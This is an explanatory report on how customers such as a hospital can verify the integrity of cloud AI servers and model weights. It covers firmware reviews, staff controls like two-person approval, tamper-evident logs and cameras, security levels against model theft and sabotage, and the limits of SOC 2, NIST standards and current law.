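- Scope 2 examines how components interact. On one device, the reviewers found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new TEE, which could have let one attack the other.
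- Scope 3 covers physical attacks. In a recent test, the reviewers disturbed a device's main chip to make it skip the signature check at startup, and soon showed that such an attack was plausible.

The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests again. The vendor then decides whether the reviewer may publish a short report, which the vendor needs to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. If the hospital finds no report for its server's firmware, it can't tell whether nobody reviewed the firmware or the vendor blocked the report because it disliked the result.

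Kondziela and colleagues stress that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. But the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists reviewed devices as "approved" and gives their makers a logo, which a buyer could easily mistake for a pass. The buyer should read the report for the scope and any open problems, and check that the firmware version in the report matches the one on its server, because the endorsement covers only that version.

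NCC Group has reviewed Caliptra's permanent code and its later firmware under S.A.F.E., a programme it helped to create. It also reviewed AWS's and Google's designs. NCC Group is respected, but customers who rely on all these reviews depend heavily on one company's judgement.

Firmware review matters especially for the BMC, the server's management computer, because the provider often uses it to install other components' firmware and collect their version numbers. An attacker who controls the BMC can install an altered version and report the approved one. Reinstalling the operating system won't remove the attacker. A separate root of trust should check the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts, and the hospital should get every other component's measurements in a report signed by that component.

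### One technician, or the whole management?

Four controls on staff recur in advice about protecting AI systems. The first is two-person approval, in which two people must agree before the system carries out a sensitive action. The system can enforce this by splitting a key between them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend two-person approval for deploying a new model, changing a dataset and updating the filters that look for poisoned data.

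Requiring two technicians for each repair works if the second person actually checks the work, but it also depends on who chooses the pairs. Suppose 2 of 20 technicians are colluding. If staff choose their own partners, those two can pair up every time. If the provider assigns pairs at random, the chance that they are paired on any one repair is 1 in 190. Over 100 repairs, the chance that they are paired at least once is still about 41%, so the provider shouldn't rely on this control alone.

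The second control is *no standing access*. Nobody has permanent administrator rights, and a technician gets access to one machine for one task, perhaps for 40 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues go further for machines that hold the most sensitive models. These run only code tested and signed in advance, and nobody may write and run new code on them interactively. Two people with the highest clearance must be in the room, and they escort everyone else, including suppliers' repair staff.

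Third, the provider keeps a log of these actions and gives somebody else a copy. The entries form a chain of hashes, like the records of a training run. If the hospital receives each hash within seconds, a technician can't rewrite the log afterwards without being detected. The provider should also send a hash every minute when nothing happens, because otherwise the hospital can't tell whether someone has switched off the log or there is nothing to record.

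The fourth is to separate the people who run the machines from those who check them. The technician who installs firmware shouldn't also keep the reference values or choose which servers to inspect. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples to see whether data filters catch them. A provider could similarly test its inspectors by putting unapproved but harmless firmware on a server.

| Control | Against one dishonest technician | Against a dishonest management |
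|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Strong, unless he has an accomplice or a careless colleague | Weak, because managers can appoint both people |
| No standing access | Limits when and where he can act, though he can misuse a real repair | Weak, because managers can grant access or change the rules |
| Log with an outside copy | Prevents him from erasing his tracks | Prevents managers from changing old entries, but they can keep an action out of the log |
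| Separate checkers | Prevents him from approving his own work | Useful only if the checkers work for someone else |
| Seals and cameras | Can reveal a visit that nobody ordered | Weak, if managers supply the seals and control the cameras |

Background checks have the same limitation, since the managers decide whom to hire. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting and monitoring, but they doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to protect against the most capable states without government help.

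Staff may be a better safeguard against dishonest managers than the rules are. Managers who want to get around all five controls need help from several people, any of whom might report them. Ruiloba Portilla lists anonymous reporting channels, rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers among the ways to verify what happens in a data centre. He considers it unclear how well these measures work, because that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

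### Joining the cameras to the chips

In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining these kinds of evidence so that outsiders could check a whole data centre. Processors, GPUs and network chips would attest to their identity and firmware. Tamper-evident cameras, which show whether someone has interfered with them, would cover the rooms, and access controls would produce a verifiable record of who went in.

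The records are more useful together because an auditor can check each against the others. For the repair in March, the attestation reports show that GPU 5 has a new identity, the door record shows two technicians entering at 14:05, the video shows them opening the hospital's server, and the repair order was to replace GPU 5. Together, these give an auditor good reason to believe that the identity changed because of the repair. If it had changed on a night when nobody entered the room, the provider would have to explain why.

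The provider may not want to share video that shows other customers' equipment, so a camera could sign its recordings and send the auditor only their hashes. The auditor would later ask to watch a few randomly chosen periods on site. Signatures and hashes don't help if the camera points the wrong way or someone holds a picture in front of it, so the auditor also has to inspect how the provider installed it. Ruiloba Portilla warns that sophisticated attackers may get around even tamper-evident cameras.

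Ansari argues that such a system should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors try to do, and doesn't have to make it impossible. This is a reasonable aim against a provider that would lose its customers if they caught it tampering. It is less reassuring against a saboteur who would accept being caught in order to succeed once.

Some parts of Aarne's proposal already exist, including attestation of individual chips and data centres' cameras and door records. Aarne said that the protocols for joining them still needed research, and that governments couldn't require such a system without precise standards. Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne mentored, looked for those standards. Of the 84 he found, 12 applied to GPUs. Seven dealt with supply chains, and he rated only one of those seven highly relevant. None specified how to produce tamper-evident logs of a server's activity. He used AI tools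 to find the standards and judge whether they were adequate, so the counts are rough, but the gaps fit what Aarne described.

Rival governments would face a harder problem, since neither may trust attestations from the other's chips. One option is to tap the network cables. A passive splitter copies the light in an optical fibre to a simple device, which hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the other side. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the data centre's operator has to supply the matching traffic. The operator then has to show which computation generated it, inside a computer room that both sides guard.

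Network taps are ordinary equipment, but nobody has built the complete system. Ruiloba Portilla cites enormous data rates and encrypted traffic as obstacles. Checking the computation requires runs that repeat exactly, and one software update can stop them from doing so. False alarms are a more awkward problem, because a cheat could disguise alterations as harmless mismatches, just as a saboteur might make tampering look like a chip fault. Inspectors also can't tap a data centre they don't know exists.

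### Stopping a thief and stopping a saboteur

The best-known security levels for AI companies don't cover sabotage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, but dealt only with theft, copying or imitation of a model's weights. It acknowledged that integrity also matters but left it out of scope. Banerjee and Aarne say integrity has no equivalent framework, and wrote their report to start filling the gap.

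Work on the highest level, SL5, has since widened beyond theft. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) gave sabotage as a reason to protect models even after a rival has caught up. She argued that once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a delay of weeks might put a company permanently behind. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's original report, also proposes protection against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

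The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 includes integrity among its goals. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to a billion dollars and several years to spend on one operation. Many of its measures, including two-person approval and signed code, help against both thieves and saboteurs.

Other measures mainly prevent theft. The draft calls for a limit on how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored. At one megabit per second, copying out a 140-gigabyte model would take 13 days. A saboteur doesn't need to copy anything out, and may need to send in only a few hundred bytes to corrupt the model. The draft therefore also calls for all outside data to stay in a separate area until automated filters have checked it, with people reviewing what the filters flag. It acknowledges that no current filter is good enough against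 a sophisticated attacker.

The draft applies different parts of the American rules for secure government facilities to the building, depending on whether the company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A hospital doesn't need most of them, but it can ask its provider which measures would stop someone from changing a model and which would only stop someone from copying it.

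### Certificates, standards and law

A provider asked such questions often sends a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often a year. The report always covers security, but the company chooses whether to add other categories, such as *processing integrity* (whether systems process data completely and accurately). An ISO 27001 certificate means that a company has been certified as having a system for managing its information-security risks.

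These documents are useful evidence that the provider's managers are not careless, and weaker evidence that its technicians are not dishonest. If a SOC 2 auditor checks 25 of 400 access requests and finds an approval for each, the provider probably follows its rule most of the time. But if one of the 400 had no approval, the auditor had only about a 6% chance of picking it. The auditor also relies largely on records that the managers supply. The hospital cannot learn from either document which firmware is on its server or whether its checkpoint is unaltered. It should also check whether the report covers the company that runs the building, since the report may not cover subcontractors.

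Official standards come closer to calling for the right evidence. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes two-person approval and a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" for software. It also suggests using signatures or hashes to verify programs when they start. The organisation that runs the system decides many of the details and collects the evidence for itself and its assessors.

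NIST is still developing a version for AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which got its present name in October 2026 and will cover the integrity of components such as model weights and settings. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline for one of five planned uses, predictive AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to include hardware when they assess the risks in their AI supply chain, but this advice is not law.

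Current laws mostly require companies to protect their systems, not to prove that they have done so. The Security Rule under American health law requires the hospital and its cloud provider to guard electronic patient records against improper alteration. The rule covers the discharge letters, but it doesn't require the provider to attest to the firmware of the server that generated them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately, but it doesn't give customers a right to inspect the evidence. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own use of computing power, with no independent technical check.

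For now, the hospital would have to put its demands in the contract. It could ask for a live copy of the log's hashes, the right to send its own inspector, and notice before anyone replaces a part. A large customer may get all of these, but a hospital with one server will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.
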